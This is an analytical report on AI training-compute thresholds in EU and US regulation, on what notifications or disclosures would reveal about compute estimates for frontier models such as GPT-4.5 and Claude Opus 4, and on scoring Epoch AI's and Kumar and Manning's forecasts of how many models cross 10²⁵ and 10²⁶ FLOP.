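The European Commission's own accounts of the change contain no compute figures. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers must notify the Commission about their most advanced models, but doesn't name any model. The press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers and also names no notified model.

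The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The same provision, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission could therefore publish a list that names the models without giving compute figures.

Such a list would be weaker evidence than the notifications, because a model's presence or absence would not prove whether it had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can add a model that used less compute if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It can also exempt a model above the threshold if the developer shows that it is not among the most advanced.

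The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in their dealings with the office. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reported that requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish the full list.

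The Commission was just as reserved in September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and could recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

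### The American thresholds

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. These reports were not public, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI passed that level in 2024, while the order was still in force, and should have reported the run. The government may therefore have received evidence that shows which of the two GPT-4.5 estimates is closer.

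The Biden administration used the same number in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule issued in January 2025. The framework classed models above 10²⁶ FLOP as "controlled models" and set special requirements for them (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

State laws then adopted the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Huxiu, retraining counts toward the total, so further training could push an older model over the threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they don't have to disclose its training compute. They can also publish such a report for a smaller model, so a report alone doesn't show that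 a model passed 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

Outsiders have learned more from voluntary statements than from these laws. Anthropic was responding to a newsletter, not a regulator, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The startup Inflection AI announced that Inflection-2 was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the EU threshold. For Inflection-2.5, it said only that training took 40% of GPT-4's compute.

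That second statement shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which side of the EU threshold a borderline model falls on. Taking 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoning that it had probably used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

### Why crossing a threshold is weak evidence

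If the public learned only that a model had passed a compute threshold, it would know only the minimum compute used. That would show whether an estimate below the threshold was too low, but it couldn't test an estimate far above it.

For example, GPT-4.5's imputed estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its hardware-based estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP are both well above the 10²⁵ threshold. OpenAI would have to notify the Commission in either case, so a confirmed notification would not favor either estimate.

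A 10²⁶ FLOP threshold falls between the imputed and hardware-based estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. If GPT-4.5 crossed it, the imputed estimate was at least 1.6x too low. That would support the hardware-based estimate but not confirm it, because a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also have crossed. If GPT-4.5 stayed below the threshold, the hardware-based estimate was at least 2.6x too high, and even the bottom of its 80% range, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was too high.

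| Model | Estimates (FLOP) | Effect of learning it passed 10²⁵ | Effect of learning whether it passed 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.6 × 10²⁶ | None | Rules out one of the two |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Little | If it did, the estimate was at least 2x too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Little | Cuts the range in two |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Above 10²⁵, or 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ | Confirms the lower limit | If it did not, the higher estimate was wrong |
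| GPT-5 | Up to 6.5 × 10²⁵ if built on GPT-4o | Little | If it did, it probably wasn't built on GPT-4o in the way outsiders suppose |

The comparison for GPT-5 would need care because generating private synthetic data could push the developer's official compute total above 10²⁶ FLOP even if the final training run stayed below it.

Two thresholds together can be more useful than either one. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below 10²⁶ FLOP. If the Commission confirmed that it was above 10²⁵, its training compute would lie between the two. A guess of 3.2 × 10²⁵, the geometric midpoint, would then be too high or too low by a factor of at most 3.2. An error of that size is within the range Epoch AI found when it tested imputation, and the guess would require no benchmark scores. The bounds would also nearly match those Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's remark about cost.

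The EU threshold will become less informative as ordinary models pass it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce the number of notifications but make each one more useful for testing estimates of the largest models.

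### Forecasts of how many models would cross

A public count of notified models would be a good test of two forecasts from spring 2025. Without one, the only way to score the forecasts is to count models using outside estimates of their compute.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For that later date, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. The projection covers separate large training runs, not every product built from them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once because DeepSeek built R1 from V3.

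Epoch AI's median scenario assumed that several past trends would continue. The compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6x a year, and the number of notable models released annually would grow 18% a year. The number of models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would grow only 11% a year. This last assumption strongly affected the early results, because in 2025 only models near the frontier could pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

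#### Counting the models

Epoch AI's survey from about mid-2025 lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and the Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Using the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 would add a third model. Grok 4 would be the fourth by the end of 2025, but only if xAI gave it a new pre-training run. Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra would bring the total to six by December 2026, although the Mythos figure is a guess and the GPT-6 figure assumes a 90-day run.

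On this count, the forecast for 2026 was 2.5x too high. The forecast for the start of 2027 would be 5x too high, and even the conservative scenario would be 1.7x too high. The true errors are probably smaller, because the count of six is a minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and many models released since then have no published estimate. Developers now disclose less, so a count based on outside estimates can be too low even if the number of large runs rises as forecast.

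There is one higher count, but it is poor evidence. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) attributed a total of 12 models to Epoch AI's database in April 2026. Epoch AI had already identified 33 models above 10²⁵, so the total might refer to models above 10²⁶, which would fit the projection well. But the figure is secondhand, and Epoch AI might have been counting something else.

The list of 33 also depends partly on open models. Seven of its compute figures come from benchmark imputation, and two more rely on it in part. Another eight models have no compute figure, only a judgment that they probably passed the threshold.

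Counts of models above 10²⁵ FLOP are uncertain for a different reason, which is that many models are close to the threshold. Six of the 33 are estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 30% error, the margin the Commission allows developers, could put any of them below the threshold. Epoch AI also named 22 models that were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but that it could not confidently rule out.

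#### Why the projection may have been too high

If the shortfall is real, slower growth in the largest training run probably explains much of it. Growing 4.6x a year from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run would reach about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, ten times the illustrative figure for GPT-6. Because Epoch AI set the size of other models relative to the largest run, fewer of them exceed 10²⁶ FLOP when that run is smaller.

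A lack of chips does not explain it. The five developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimated together had enough chips at the end of 2025 to complete about 190 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

#### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). They started from Epoch AI's counts at the time, which were about 30 and 2 models, respectively.

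The forecast starts with the world's total AI compute. It assumes that this total will grow about 4.1x a year and that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In simulations of past years, the largest model of each year got between 5% and 50% of the training compute. The forecast adjusts that range to account for an expected increase in the number of developers competing at the frontier.

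The 40% share looks too high, since OpenAI's final training runs took only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. If other developers are similar, the forecast will be too high, unless Kumar and Manning also underestimated the total compute at the start. They had reason to expect some errors that would make it too low, because Epoch AI's database of notable models, which they used, misses many smaller models, and their count excludes models modified by other companies.

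Kumar and Manning made one prediction that can already be checked. They forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The largest known run of 2025 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the best available estimates, Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth were right at the threshold, and Meta had only previewed Behemoth.

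| Forecast | Due | Models counted so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: about 10 above 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2026 | 4 | Up to 2.5x too high; weak evidence |
| Epoch AI: about 30 above 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | 6 | Still open; probably too high |
| Kumar and Manning: 14 to 16 within a factor of ten of the largest run | 2025 | 4 to 6 | Up to 4x too high; weak evidence |
| Kumar and Manning: 165 above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | At least 33 and 6 | Too early to score |

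The two forecasts are not independent. Both used Epoch AI's database, including its estimates for closed models, and both assumed that compute would be spread across models roughly as in the past. If developers keep putting most of their new computing power into experiments and serving customers, both forecasts will be too high.
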